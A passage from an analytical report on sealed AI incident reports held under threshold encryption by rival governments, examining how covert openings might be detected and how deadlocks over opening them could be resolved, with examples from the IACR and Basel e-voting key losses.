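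A deposit on 5 July would probably have been voluntary. European rules may not cover the model that OpenAI blames, because the company never released it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). The later intrusion also involved a released model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Bastians and Herbosch (2026, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*) consider that incident reportable but warn that future ones may not be. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the intrusion. On 5 July, however, the company knew only of damage to its own systems.

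The case for opening a sealed report would have been stronger if the victim had been a bank in a rival bloc. The bank's government could not have ordered OpenAI to answer questions, and might have suspected an American attack. A report timestamped before the intrusion would have been valuable evidence that it was an accident. But this would have required OpenAI to deposit the report on 5 July, with a category and severity that would prompt a foreign bank to look more closely.

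## Detecting an opening that was not authorised

Every trigger in the previous section works only if the holders wait for it. If B1, B2 and N don't wait, they can open bloc A's report, because each has a copy and three shares are enough. They can compute their partial decryptions privately on a laptop, combine them and read the report. This is a covert opening, in which a quorum decrypts without the required trigger and without the depositor's knowledge. Nothing changes in A1's or A2's copy of the file, and no message reaches the depositor. Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues (2024) point out in *Secret Sharing with Snitching* that whoever split the secret can't tell that this has happened without listening in on the holders, let alone prove it to a judge.

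The conspirators can learn something from the report without reading it by using secure multiparty computation, in which several parties calculate a result from their secrets without showing the secrets to each other. For example, B1, B2 and N could enter their shares and learn only whether the report mentions a particular bank. None of them would then have the text or another holder's share, so an investigator couldn't rely on finding either.

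Better record-keeping doesn't solve the problem. *VeilAudit* (2025), a design for tracing blockchain users, publicly records each authorisation to reveal someone's identity. Li and colleagues' design, which also traces blockchain users, has regulators record every decryption on a blockchain, with its transaction, time, participants and authorisation. But the decryption itself happens off the blockchain, so regulators who could use their shares without making the entry would leave no trace.

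To do better, a designer must either prevent the holders from having both the ciphertext and free use of their shares, or make them afraid of each other.

### Transparent decryption

One approach puts each share inside an automatic machine, called a trustee, that uses the share only for requests in a public log. *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)* (Cheval, Moreira and Ryan, 2023) describes a minimal system of this kind.

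The log is a Merkle tree. Its operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single root hash covers the whole log. To prove that entry 3 is in a log of four, the operator supplies the hash of entry 4 and the hash that covers entries 1 and 2. Anyone can combine these with entry 3 and check that the result matches the root. A proof for a log of a thousand entries needs about ten hashes, or 320 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes.

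Each trustee stores its key share, a signing key and the root of the log as it last saw it. Suppose that B1 wants to open Monday's report:

1. B1 sends the report's ciphertext to the log's operator, who adds it as a request and computes a new root.
2. The operator supplies two proofs. One shows that the request is in the new log, and the other shows that the new log is the old one with entries added and none removed or changed.
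3. B1 sends the ciphertext, the new root and both proofs to the trustees.
4. Each trustee checks the proofs. If both are valid, it replaces the old root with the new one and returns its partial decryption. Otherwise it returns nothing.
5. B1 combines three partial decryptions and reads the report.
6. The depositor sends a trustee a random number. The trustee signs the number together with its latest root, so the depositor knows that the signature is fresh.
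7. The depositor gets the log from the operator, checks it against the signed root and looks for its own ciphertext.

Without the proof that the log has only grown, a dishonest operator could show the trustees a throwaway log containing the request and show the depositor one without it. If the operator denies access or supplies inconsistent data, the depositor should assume that someone has read its report, so nobody has to trust the operator.

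Cheval and colleagues checked the protocol with ProVerif, a program that analyses security protocols automatically. They proved that if anyone else learns an honest depositor's secret, and the depositor successfully checks the log, the depositor will find the request in it. The attacker in their model controls both the log and the person making requests, and can run the protocol any number of times. The analysis takes a couple of seconds on an ordinary computer.

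The proof's model leaves out threshold decryption, so each trustee in it has a whole key. The proof therefore doesn't cover a three-of-five system in which the operator shows the request to three trustees and hides it from the other two. In such a system, the depositor should ask all five trustees for their signed roots and treat a missing answer as a warning.

The basic trustee also decrypts anything that appears in the log, whoever asked for it. For sealed reports, each entry would have to include the holders' signed approvals, and the trustee would have to check them. The trustee could still work offline, because the proofs are small enough to carry to a vault as a printed code. The depositor's checks would need trips to the vault too, so they might happen weekly instead of hourly.

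The system depends on the trustees following their program. Cheval and colleagues suggest that reputable charities or foundations could run the trustees on hardware that attests to the software it is running, or that dedicated security chips could serve as trustees. Governments would hold the key shares for sealed reports, and some have laboratories that specialise in extracting secrets from chips. A holder that extracts its share, or kept a copy when the group created the key, can again take part in opening a report without detection.

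This also conflicts with the earlier suggestion that rival states write their own software. Bloc A would want to know exactly what runs on B1's machine, and B1 would prefer to keep that private. As a possible compromise, each state could build several identical machines and let the others choose one at random to take apart. That would catch a crude back door, but not a copy of the share kept outside the machine.

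### Opening in two stages

*VeilFL* (Mishra, Abidin and Preneel, 2026) connects a public log to two separate committees. The paper is about federated learning, in which many participants train a shared AI model without handing over their data. If an anonymous participant breaks the rules, the first committee can reveal a code that links the participant's offences to each other but not to a name. The second committee can identify the participant only after the log contains a set number of linked offences. Each stage takes at most 4.3 milliseconds of computing.

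Separate committees could likewise control the two layers of a sealed report. The second would act only after confirming from the log that the first had opened the response layer and that the reading panel needed more information. A rogue quorum in the first committee would get the containment advice but not the exploit.

Mishra and colleagues assume that dishonest members never reach the threshold in either committee while a key is in use. They also assume that the committees have no members in common, and that the log is run honestly and shows everyone the same entries. They therefore do not try to defend against a covert quorum. Separating the committees could limit the damage from such a quorum, but nobody would notice it. Separate committees would also need more holders, and the same few governments might appoint both.

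### Break-glass encryption

*Break-glass Encryption* (Scafuro, 2019) considers a user who stores encrypted files with a cloud company and then loses the key. The company should be able to help open each file once, without learning what is in it. If it opens a file without permission, the user should be able to detect this and prove it to others. None of this should require a trusted third party. Scafuro rejects giving the key to a group of people, because the user would never notice if the group decided to decrypt the files.

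The user puts the key in a tamper-proof hardware token and gives the token to the company. To open a file, the company gives the token the file and a signed request. The token returns the text, encrypted for the requester, and a new version of the file that contains a hidden mark and the signed request. The user sees the mark the next time they download the file, and the signature proves who is responsible.

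A dishonest company would keep the old, unmarked version of a file and hand that back. To counter this, Scafuro includes the time of the last update in each file and requires the company to have the token re-encrypt every file at regular intervals. If the user receives an out-of-date file, that counts as evidence of cheating. The token also keeps a record of which files it opened recently, so the company can't have it re-encrypt an unmarked copy of one of those.

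Someone who has lost every key has no secret left to prove their identity. The company therefore sends an alert to an address the user registered earlier and waits. An owner who still has their keys can object, and if nobody objects, the company treats that as permission. The token doesn't check any of this, but people examine the permission afterwards if there is a dispute.

Scafuro calls the construction "admittedly impractical" and presents it as evidence that the goal is achievable, but leaves open whether hardware tokens are necessary. The security proof treats the token as a sealed box. It does not cover side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from things like a chip's power use and are probably what a national laboratory would try first.

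For sealed reports, a token containing the whole key would also defeat the purpose of splitting it. Giving each holder a token with one share would avoid this, but the result would be close to transparent decryption, with marks in the files instead of entries in a log. The rule about silence would also work poorly here, because a depositor could block any opening by objecting. The alert is worth copying without the veto. The holders could notify the depositor, wait 12 hours for its comments and then decide for themselves.

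### Keeping the ciphertext somewhere else

Key shares are useless without the ciphertext, so a depositor could leave it with a custodian who has no key share and who publishes every request before releasing anything. *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (2026) divides responsibilities similarly in its design for statements that become public only after enough people have signed. Each trustee has one key share, and an independent auditor settles disputes about whether a valid submission was included.

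The custodian would need to keep only the report's encrypted AES key, which takes up a few hundred bytes with ElGamal. The holders can all have the large file, as long as no one but the custodian has that encrypted key. This would also help with the quantum threat described earlier, because a rival who stored the large file would have to break AES.

With the invented figures used earlier, an attacker had a 0.12% chance of controlling three of five holders. If the attacker also had to control a custodian, and had a 5% chance of doing so, the combined risk would be 0.006%. But if the custodian is unreachable 10% of the time, the chance that an opening is possible falls from 99% to 89%. Having two custodians with a copy each would bring that chance back to 98%, while the risk of a covert opening would rise to about 0.011%.

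Scafuro objects that under this arrangement the custodian and whoever has the key can conspire to decrypt at any time without a trace. The depositor must also protect the encrypted AES key on its way to the custodian, because a rival who records it then no longer needs the custodian.

The mandatory depositor's share described earlier is the strictest version of this idea. It prevents covert openings but gives the depositor a veto. A custodian also has a veto, although a neutral custodian has much less reason to use it.

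### Tracing a leaked key

A quorum might sell the ability to decrypt instead of using it. In *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing* (2024), Boneh, Partap and Rotem pointed out that conspirators in ordinary threshold systems can profit from this without risk. They can build a master key that does not reveal who made it, and they can also frame somebody else. In the toy example, B1, B2 and N have the shares 2, 3 and 1. Only one parabola fits all three, and it gives A1's share as 10. They could sell that share, and the leak would appear to come from A1.

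Threshold traitor tracing makes it possible to trace a leaked key to its holder. Every holder gets either a "left" key or a "right" key for each of many positions, and each holder's pattern of left and right keys is unique. Each ciphertext uses one randomly chosen position and has a left part and a right part that both lead to the same message.

Suppose investigators obtain a pirate decoder, a program that decrypts reports for its buyer. They send it a ciphertext for position 12 with nonsense in the right part. If B1, B2 and N all have left keys at that position, the decoder can't detect the nonsense and returns the normal answer, from which the investigators learn something about its makers' keys. A group with both left and right keys there could detect the nonsense and program the decoder to give misleading answers. The patterns of left and right keys therefore come from a fingerprinting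 code, which is designed so that the answers over many positions still identify at least one real member of the group.

B1 and B2 might instead sell a decoder that needs one more partial decryption from the buyer. Boneh and colleagues' methods can trace such a device if it works whenever it has enough partial decryptions. If the device accepts only the exact number it is missing, the methods can't trace it in general, but they can confirm or rule out a suspected group. With five holders there are ten possible pairs, so investigators could test them all.

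Later papers fix some weaknesses. Bhattacharyya, Bormet and colleagues found in *CCA-Secure Traceable Threshold (ID-based) Encryption and Application* that an attacker could disguise a ciphertext in the 2024 schemes, much as the rival did with (9, 3) in the earlier example. A dishonest sender could also make one ciphertext that decrypts differently for different quorums, which would let a depositor show one account to bloc B and another to the neutral holders. Their own schemes prevent both attacks but use pairing-based cryptography, which the NSA has told operators to look for.

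Many of the schemes identify only one culprit. Boneh, Partap and Zhandry (2026) prove in *Catching Many Traitors in Threshold Traitor Tracing* that, with all existing techniques, catching nearly the whole quorum requires ciphertexts that grow with the threshold. This matters for a blockchain committee with hundreds of members, but much less for a three-of-five group. Canard, Papon and Phan (2025) observe in *Public Traceability in Threshold Decryption* that the 2024 schemes built on these codes leave tracing to a central authority. This could be a bigger obstacle, because rival states would have to agree on who that authority should be.

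All of this requires having a decoder to test. Boneh and colleagues imagine a whistleblower handing one over, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues imagine the police buying one. A careful quorum could avoid both scenarios by keeping its keys and selling decryption as an anonymous service, which it could shut down at the first suspicious ciphertext. Boneh and colleagues think buyers might dislike this service because the sellers would see the contents first.

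That helps little with sealed reports, because a government that wants to know about a rival's model doesn't need to sell a decoder. If B1, B2 and N read the report and tell no one, there is no decoder to trace.

Research on traceable secret sharing has the same limit. In an example from *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications* (2022), a collector offers Bob $100 for information computed from his share of Alice's secret. Traceable schemes aim to make Bob risk giving the collector proof that he cheated. *Traceable Quantum Secret Sharing* (Qiao, Long and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to quantum information but covers only groups smaller than the threshold. Groups that meet the threshold can reconstruct the secret and leak it "without leaving a meaningful tracing target".

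### Setting conspirators against each other

Dziembowski and colleagues designed their scheme so that any illegal reconstruction of the secret leaves at least one of the participants able to prove it to a judge.

The scheme requires a very large number of hashes to stop the conspirators from using multiparty computation to escape detection. One machine can compute the hashes quickly, but Dziembowski and colleagues assume that a group can't do so jointly while its members keep their inputs secret from one another. Even if the dealer and all the other holders collude, they can't produce false evidence against an honest holder. The judge can be a program on a blockchain that confiscates money the holders deposited in advance. Where reputation matters more than money, the accuser can publish the proof instead.

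In the running example, bloc B needs N's help, and N could expose bloc B afterwards. Suppose reading the report is worth 5 to bloc B and there is a 10% chance N will do so. A fine of more than 50 should then deter bloc B, if somebody can collect it.

The scheme works on a shared secret that the holders rebuild. It would therefore work where each depositor splits a fresh AES key for its own report, but not with a joint key that must never exist in one place. The judge would also need to know which openings were allowed, or holders could be fined for following the rules.

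Detection fails if one party controls k shares, because no other shareholder is involved who could expose the opening. Dziembowski and colleagues say that security is impossible in that case. B1 and B2 already answer to one government. If N secretly worked for that government too, as Crypto AG did for the CIA, bloc B could read everything without the risk of a participant reporting it. An outsider who stole three shares could do the same.

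Conspirators can also organise to keep each other quiet. *Breaking Omertà* (Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) studies protocols in which members of a conspiracy submit proof against each other. It also considers "smart collusion", in which the conspirators coordinate through something like a smart contract, which might fine anyone who talked.

### What each design can do

The table takes k colluding holders as the opponent.

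| Design | Prevents a covert opening | Detects it | Identifies a culprit | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain threshold decryption | No | No | No | Any quorum |
| Transparent decryption | No | Yes | Yes, if requests carry signatures | Shares extracted or copied from the machines |
| Break-glass token | No | Yes, at the depositor's next check | Yes | Breaking into the token |
| Two committees | Only for the second layer | No | No | A quorum in each committee |
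| Separate custodian | Yes | No | No | A dishonest or hacked custodian |
| Depositor's mandatory share | Yes | No | No | Theft of the depositor's share |
| Traitor tracing | No | Only if a decoder turns up | At least one | Reading in private |
| Snitching | No | Only if a conspirator talks | Yes | One party controlling k shares |

For sealed reports, a custodian probably offers the most protection for the least effort, since it needs no new cryptography and no inspection of anyone's hardware. Transparent decryption would be a useful addition. Traitor tracing is the most researched option, but it addresses the sale of keys, which is a bigger problem for blockchains than for governments.

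If the holders have extracted their shares and the custodian is dishonest, a depositor might still catch them with a decoy. Companies already plant fake passwords in their own networks and watch for anyone who uses them. A developer on the fixed deposit schedule described earlier could fill a few of its blank files with false reports, each containing a password for a server that nobody has a reason to visit. A login would show that somebody had read the file. The developer should commit in advance to which files are decoys, so that it can't later dismiss a real report as one. A quorum that reads the files without trying the passwords would not be caught this way.

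### A government that would accept the blame

Detection deters people who have something to lose from it. Scafuro intends break-glass encryption for well-known cloud companies, which would lose all their customers if they were caught spying on one. She considers it unsuitable for an operator with no reputation to protect. A government has a reputation, but it may decide that reading the report is worth the damage to that reputation. It might also announce the opening itself and say that its hospitals were in danger, and many of its citizens would approve.

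Detection would still help the depositor, who could then respond. Suppose that a secret reading does a developer 10 units of harm if it never finds out, but only 4 if it learns the same day and can change its passwords, fix the flaw and warn others. Prompt detection then prevents 6 units of harm, even if nobody punishes bloc B. If the report contains instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous, the developer can't fix anything, and the harm is the same whether or not it learns of the reading. Detection is therefore a reasonable safeguard for reports about software flaws. For knowledge that nobody can take back, the depositor needs to prevent unauthorised reading, either by keeping a mandatory share or by depositing only a fingerprint.

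Detection may also make reports more candid. The earlier calculation assumed that covert openings were as likely as authorised ones, and the penalty needed for a thin report was 40. If the risk of being caught made covert openings only a quarter as likely as authorised ones, the penalty needed would fall to 25.

An accused government could claim that someone had hacked its machine, and this would sometimes be true. The holders could avoid this dispute by agreeing that each is responsible for any use of its share, no matter who used it. That would be hard on a holder that had been hacked, but it would give every holder a reason to guard its share.

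### When to publish the log

Publishing a request immediately gives everyone the best chance of spotting abuse, but it can reveal too much. If B1's request appeared in public on Thursday, the intruder in its hospitals would learn that bloc B had noticed the traffic and linked it to Monday's incident. The intruder might then delete the evidence or speed up the attack. Scafuro mentions a milder version of this problem, in which posting a break-glass request on a blockchain reveals that one of the company's customers has lost a key.

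Delaying the whole entry would be worse, because until it appeared, a covert opening would look exactly like an authorised one. The holders could instead publish a commitment to the request immediately and the full request later. The commitment would reveal only that somebody had asked to open something, and nobody could remove or backdate it because the log's root would cover it. The trustees would receive the full request privately and check that it matched the commitment. Every neutral holder would also have a copy of the request, so any of them could publish it when the delay ended, even if the others wanted to keep it secret.

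The depositor should normally be told of a petition immediately. It may be able to say that the holders have picked the wrong report, or supply the advice without an opening. This is difficult when bloc B suspects that bloc A caused the incident deliberately and doesn't want to warn it. But A1 and A2 are holders and would see the petition, so keeping it from the depositor would require keeping it from them too. A system that allowed this would let bloc B and N open reports without bloc A's knowledge, which the log is supposed to expose.

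Thirty days would be a reasonable limit for publishing the full request, because most of the urgent defensive work should be over by then. The limit could be extended once if the neutral holders agreed that an attack was still under way. It should be part of the rules attached to each report when the depositor seals it, so that a quorum can't lengthen it afterwards to hide an embarrassing decision.

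The names of the holders who approved an opening may need to stay secret for longer, particularly if N is a small state that depends on trade with bloc A. *Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private Accountability* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a possible method. Anyone can check that a large enough group signed a decision, but identifying the signers requires the consent of a second group, called notaries. The signers choose the notaries in this design, so the holders would choose who could expose them. For sealed reports, the agreement should instead name the notaries before the first deposit, and the depositor's government should have a say in the choice.

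## When holders disagree, refuse or lose their shares

On Thursday B1 asks the other holders to open Monday's report, and B2 agrees. A1 replies that the evidence is too thin. Nobody answers the phone at A2. N's duty officer says that the device storing N's share has stopped working. B1 has two partial decryptions and needs a third. The report stays sealed whether the missing one reflects refusal, silence or loss, but B1's next step depends on the reason. A1 might respond to better evidence, A2's staff may be asleep, and N needs a new share.

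Holders can also disguise one failure as another. A government that doesn't want to be blamed for refusing can ignore calls or report a broken device. The monthly test suggested earlier lets a holder prove that it has its share, but no test can prove that a share is gone. If N passed the test every month and then reported a loss the day after B1's petition, the other holders would be suspicious, but N might be telling the truth.

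The rules can discourage holders from disguising a refusal as a delay or a lost share. The holders could require each holder to sign a receipt within an hour and a yes or no within twelve hours, and record both in the log. They could replace a holder's lost share once, which is possible while k other shares remain, and remove the holder after a second loss. A government that wanted to refuse would then usually do best to refuse openly.

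### Two elections that nobody could count

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) elects its leaders online with Helios, which encrypts the ballots. In 2025, three trustees each held part of the decryption key, and all three parts were needed to count the votes, but one trustee lost his. *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025) reproduces the association's announcement, which calls the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" and explains that all three parts were required so that no two trustees could collude to decide the outcome or read individual votes.

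The trustee was Moti Yung, a cryptographer who helped find the later attacks on Clipper and co-authored the 1995 method for refreshing shares. The IACR started a new election at once, according to heise online's *WTF*. This time any two of the three keys would be enough, and the trustees would have to follow a set procedure for looking after them. Yung resigned as a trustee.

A two-of-three rule would have saved the first election, but it also lets two trustees collude to decrypt the ballots, which the old rule was meant to prevent. Readers pointed this out in the comments on Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025), and one of them recommended a three-of-five rule. Even a three-of-four rule would have tolerated one lost key while still protecting against two colluding trustees, though it would have required one more volunteer.

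The Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt had a worse failure in March 2026. About 10,300 citizens living abroad and 30 voters with disabilities could vote online in that month's national referendums. To open the electronic ballot box, the canton needed a key stored on a USB stick. Officials tried three sticks, all with the correct code, and none worked, according to Swissinfo's *E-voting debacle in Basel* (2026). A spokesman said the people involved had done this successfully countless times. The canton delayed publishing its result until 21 March in case someone found a solution, but nobody did. Kanton Basel-Stadt's final result sheet, *Eidgenössische Abstimmung vom 8. März 2026* (2026), lists 2,048 electronic votes as unreadable and uncounted.

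Bluewin's *Electronic votes probably cannot be counted in the canton of Basel-Stadt* reports that the canton first said it had no indications of manipulation by third parties. Police specialists then found grounds for an initial suspicion of electoral fraud. Swissinfo's *Basel e-voting glitch leaves 2,000 votes uncounted* reports that prosecutors opened a criminal case and that there was a separate external investigation. Almost nine months later, Inside IT's *Kantone weiten Tests von E-Voting aus* (2026) still described the cause only as a technical breakdown, and Basel's online voting remained suspended. Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court had declared one voter's complaint inadmissible because the canton had already accepted that it violated her political rights.

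Reversemode's *A Swiss E-Voting Mystery* (2026), written by a security researcher who has found serious flaws in Swiss Post's voting software, suggests sabotage. Hardened USB sticks often erase themselves after several wrong PINs, so anyone with physical access could have destroyed all three. Sabotage is a guess, but the researcher is right to doubt a coincidence, because if each stick independently had a 1% chance of failing, all three would fail together about once in a million votes. Three sticks from one batch, or three written by one faulty computer, could also fail together without anyone intending it.

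Accounts differed on whether one stick or several had failed, according to a question in the Grosser Rat Basel-Stadt, the canton's parliament, which also asked whether there was a backup. If all three sticks failed, no threshold would have saved these votes, because even a one-of-three rule needs one working stick. A copy on another medium in another building might have helped, as might an earlier test. The canton reported the problem on 5 March, three days before the count, when many people had already cast votes that only the missing key could decrypt.

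If holders of sealed reports all bought the same model of security module, they could repeat Basel's failure on a larger scale, because a firmware fault could destroy five shares in five countries on the same day. Self-erasing devices turn a possible theft into a certain loss. This is worthwhile in a three-of-five system, which still works after losing two shares, but disastrous in a five-of-five system, which needs every share. An official could also trigger the erasure to block openings permanently.

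The IACR could ask its members to vote again. Similarly, a developer that still has a copy of a report can reseal it under a new key. If the developer has gone bankrupt and deleted its files, a lock-out is permanent.

### Calls that nobody answered

Elmgren and Koh give several examples of silence between the United States and China. Calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the air collision near Hainan Island in 2001. China left the Defense Telephone Link dormant during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and the balloon incident of 2023. It did not formally suspend the line in either case, but in 2022 it cancelled several related military dialogues, which made the line effectively unusable.

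Four cases that went badly can't show how often calls succeed, but they do suggest that calls are most likely to go unanswered during a crisis, when the two governments have the most to discuss. The earlier calculations gave each holder a 10% chance of being unreachable at any time. If bloc A's two holders are instead both unreachable in half of all crises, and otherwise have the same 10% chance, the chance of reaching enough holders in a crisis falls from 99% to 86% when three of five are required, and from 92% to 46% when four are required.

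Slow procedures can exclude a holder just as a failure to respond would. A holder that needed 48 hours' notice, like the Defense Telephone Link, could never take part in a decision due within 12 hours. Elmgren and Koh prefer a civilian channel because political shocks may disrupt military ones more easily, and they recommend using it regularly between emergencies. Both ideas would suit holders of key shares, but a government that wanted to show its anger could still tell a civilian office to stop answering.

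### Selling consent

A holder whose consent is essential can charge for it. Economists call this hold-up, where one party commits to an arrangement and another then demands a high price for the cooperation needed to make it work.

Suppose the threshold is four, so bloc B and N need either A1 or A2. The opening is worth 90 to bloc B and would mean a loss of 10 for bloc A's developer. Bloc A could ask for 10 as compensation, but it could also ask for almost 90, perhaps in the form of a relaxed export control or a dropped court case, and bloc B would still be slightly better off agreeing. If the information loses 20 of its value each day, bloc A can ask for at most 70 on Friday. It therefore has a reason to settle quickly, unless it wants a reputation as a hard bargainer for next time.

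The problem gets worse when more holders have a veto. If three holders must all agree and each demands 40 for an opening worth 90, the total price is 120 and the opening doesn't happen, even though everyone could have gained at a lower price.

Competition between neutral holders lowers the price they can charge for cooperating. In the earlier group of seven with a threshold of four, bloc B needs any two of the three neutral holders when bloc A refuses. If one asks for 40, bloc B can turn to the other two, so none can charge much more than its effort is worth unless all three agree on a price. In a three-of-five system, N has no competitor. Lower prices are therefore another reason to have several neutral holders, besides availability and secrecy.

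Secret voting would help less. In a large group, someone who buys a vote can't tell whether the seller voted as agreed. But with five holders and bloc A opposed, a successful opening proves that N voted for it.

A government can also hold out for concessions before the system exists. Elmgren and Koh write that a key American concern would be that China might seek concessions in exchange for joining an incident channel, as it has with earlier arrangements. They think the strongest safeguard is for both governments to see roughly equal risks, because then neither gains by withholding its participation. This is a good argument about joining, but it is weaker when the holders must decide whether to open a particular sealed record, because only one bloc may have intruders in its hospitals at the time.

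The holders' agreement could require any holder that refuses to help decrypt to choose a reason from a fixed list, such as weak evidence or excessive danger, and forbid holders from trading their decisions for unrelated favours. Governments could easily hide such a trade by citing an approved reason, but the ban would at least give an official in a small neutral state a respectable reason to decline an offer from a large trading partner.

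### What the remedies cost

Most remedies for deadlock give someone another way to open a report, and a thief or a rogue quorum can use it too.

| Remedy | Refusal | Silence | Loss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold that falls with time | Helps, if enough others agree | Helps | Helps, down to the lower threshold | A patient group needs fewer shares |
| Consent presumed from silence | No help | Helps | No help | Slow or cut-off holders count as agreeing |
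| Emergency panel | Helps | Helps | Helps | A smaller group to bribe or hack |
| Deputy holders | No help | Helps | Helps | More places to steal a share |
| Pre-agreed default | Settles the result | Settles the result | Only if the default has its own key | One side gains bargaining power |
| Drills | No help | Gives warning | Gives warning | Staff time, and rivals learn who is slow |

**Presuming consent from silence** requires a way to use a silent holder's share. Each holder could set its machine to answer any valid petition after 12 hours unless an officer intervenes. The machine would then have to stay connected, so the share would lose the protection of offline storage. Anyone who could cut bloc A's communications for 12 hours would obtain its consent. If a government needed 48 hours to arrange a call, its presumed consent would take effect 36 hours before it could object.

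The unanswered calls of 1999 and 2001 are also hard to read as agreement. A fairer rule would start the 12 hours only when a named duty officer had signed for the petition. A government that disliked the rule could tell its officer not to sign, or could refuse every petition automatically. Automatic refusal would still be an improvement, because everyone would know they had been refused and could stop waiting.

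**An emergency panel** would have its own key to the response layer. For example, any two of three neutral engineers could open that layer if the ordinary holders failed to decide. With the illustrative 5% chance of an attacker controlling any one person, the chance of an attacker controlling at least two of the engineers is 0.7%, about six times the risk for a three-of-five group. That may be acceptable for containment advice, which soon goes out of date, but it would be a poor way to protect an exploit. The emergency panel could act without the ordinary holders, unlike the reading panel described earlier, which reads only what the holders decrypt for it.

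**Deputy holders** cover for absence and accidents, but giving each deputy a full copy of the holder's share gives a thief two places to try. If each place has a 5% chance of being robbed, the chance of losing at least three of five shares rises from 0.12% to 0.8%. It is better to split each share again among three offices in the same country, any two of which can use it. If each office has a 10% chance of being unreachable and a 5% chance of being robbed, the chance that the country's share is unavailable falls from 10% to 2.8%, and the chance that a thief gets it falls from 5% to 0.7%. These figures assume that the offices fail independently, and Basel's sticks apparently did not. Splitting also doesn't prevent refusal, since one minister can order all three offices to refuse.

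Drills show whether people answer, whether devices work and how long everything takes. They would also slowly replace some of the invented percentages with measured ones. At the usual 95% confidence level, a holder that passes twelve monthly drills in a row could still have a true failure rate as high as about 22%. Five years of perfect monthly drills would lower that limit to about 5%. These figures would apply only to ordinary months, and the record of the hotlines suggests that failure rates are different in a crisis.

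Some drills should therefore come without warning, at night, and require the holders to make a decision as well as show that their devices work. Basel found its fault only after people had voted, so the holders should also test a new key before anyone seals a report with it, when a bad key can still be replaced without harm.

### A threshold that falls with time

The threshold for a set of key shares doesn't change over time, so a depositor that wants it to fall must arrange this when it seals the report. One way is to seal the same file key twice, so that any four of the five holders can recover it immediately and any three can recover it after a chosen date. To make the second seal, the depositor splits the file key into two random-looking numbers that add up to it. It seals one so that any three of the five holders can recover it, and encrypts the other so that reading it requires a key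 that nobody will have before that date.

This last step is called time-release encryption, and working software for it exists. A network of organisations called drand runs what cryptographers call a beacon, which publishes a fresh random number at regular intervals, every three seconds on its faster service. To produce each number, a threshold of drand's members must jointly sign the serial number of that round. *tlock* (2023), by Nicolas Gailly, Kelsey Melissaris and Yolan Romailler, describes how to use the signature on a future round as a decryption key. The method relies on identity-based encryption, in which any text can serve as a public key. Here the text is the round number, and the matching private key is the signature that drand will publish anyway.

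Setting a calendar date is therefore easy. At one round every three seconds, a day has 28,800 rounds, so a depositor that wants the lower threshold to apply after 30 days adds 864,000 to the current round number and encrypts to that round. The depositor doesn't need drand's permission, and drand's members never learn that the report exists.

"24 hours after a logged petition" is much harder. On Monday nobody knows when B1 will petition, or whether it will, so the depositor has no round number to use. drand signs every round on schedule, regardless of what is in any log. The depositor would need another committee that signs a fixed sentence, such as "a petition for report 17 has been in the log for 24 hours", only when it is true. The depositor could encrypt to that sentence on Monday, much as it would to a round number. The wording must match exactly, so it can't include the date of the petition.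 The committee has to check the log and the time and be honest, because its signature would work even if the sentence were false.

If the committee consists of the same five holders and any three can sign, B1, B2 and N can sign on Monday night and skip the wait. If bloc A has a veto on the committee, it can block the second seal as easily as the first. The committee therefore needs members from outside both blocs, and someone has to appoint them.

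Even with an honest committee, three holders can open a report sealed under a four-of-five rule if they wait. If B1, B2 and N file a petition and A1 and A2 refuse, three shares are enough 24 hours later, so Bloc A can delay the opening but can't veto it. If the extra key is released on a calendar date, the three don't have to petition. After that date the key is available to everybody, and they can open the report in private, as in any three-of-five system. The safety of a report that must stay secret for years is therefore limited by the lowest threshold it will ever have. With the earlier figures, lowering the threshold from four to three raises the chance that an attacker controls enough holders about 39-fold.

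The version with a petition may well still be better than plain three of five, which gives no warning, or plain four of five, which lets bloc A block every opening. As long as the committee is honest and publishes its signature, three holders can't use the second seal in secret. The depositor also gets a day to respond. But this is effectively a three-of-five system with a day's notice, and bloc A should understand that before it joins.

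The second seal also depends on drand or the committee lasting long enough. If a beacon closed before the chosen date, the threshold would never fall from four to three, though any four holders could still open the report. The threshold would fall early if enough of the beacon's members signed a future round ahead of time, or if someone broke the pairing-based cryptography that tlock uses, which is one of the types the NSA told operators to look out for. An attacker who succeeded would still need three shares.

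Time-lock puzzles avoid the need for a committee by hiding the key behind a long calculation that more computers can't speed up much. The delay is hard to predict. In 1999 Ronald Rivest published a puzzle designed to take about 35 years, and a programmer solved it in 2019 after roughly three and a half years of computing. A puzzle also can't be set to open 24 hours after a petition, because anyone with a copy can start solving it on the day of the deposit.

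### How chip proposals handle deadlock

Proposals to govern AI chips involve a similar trade-off between deadlock and abuse. In 2025 James Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues proposed "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" in a series of reports. Under their proposal, an AI chip would have a secure processor that checks whether the chip's work follows a set of rules, such as a limit on the size of a training run. The chip's owner couldn't change the rules alone, because an update would need signatures from k of n approved parties. The threshold would therefore apply to signing instead of decryption. The proposals have not led to a deployed system that several governments control jointly.

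The reports describe several ways to divide this power. A veto protects a state from rules that would disable its chips, but it also lets that state block a change that everyone else considers urgent. A supermajority rule removes the single veto and lets a large enough coalition overrule the rest. Rules can also expire unless the parties renew them. If they expire, the chips return to a baseline that everyone accepted at the start, so the parties know in advance what a deadlock will lead to, and the chips need only a reliable clock to carry it out.

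Vetoes and supermajorities carry over to sealed reports fairly directly, since both are thresholds or combinations of thresholds. Expiry doesn't carry over to an opening. If a bad chip rule costs a developer 1 unit a day and lapses after 90 days, the developer loses at most 90 units, but no later vote can make a rival forget a sealed report it has read. Opening a technical layer should therefore require consent at least as broad as changing a chip rule does, even if the same members decide both.

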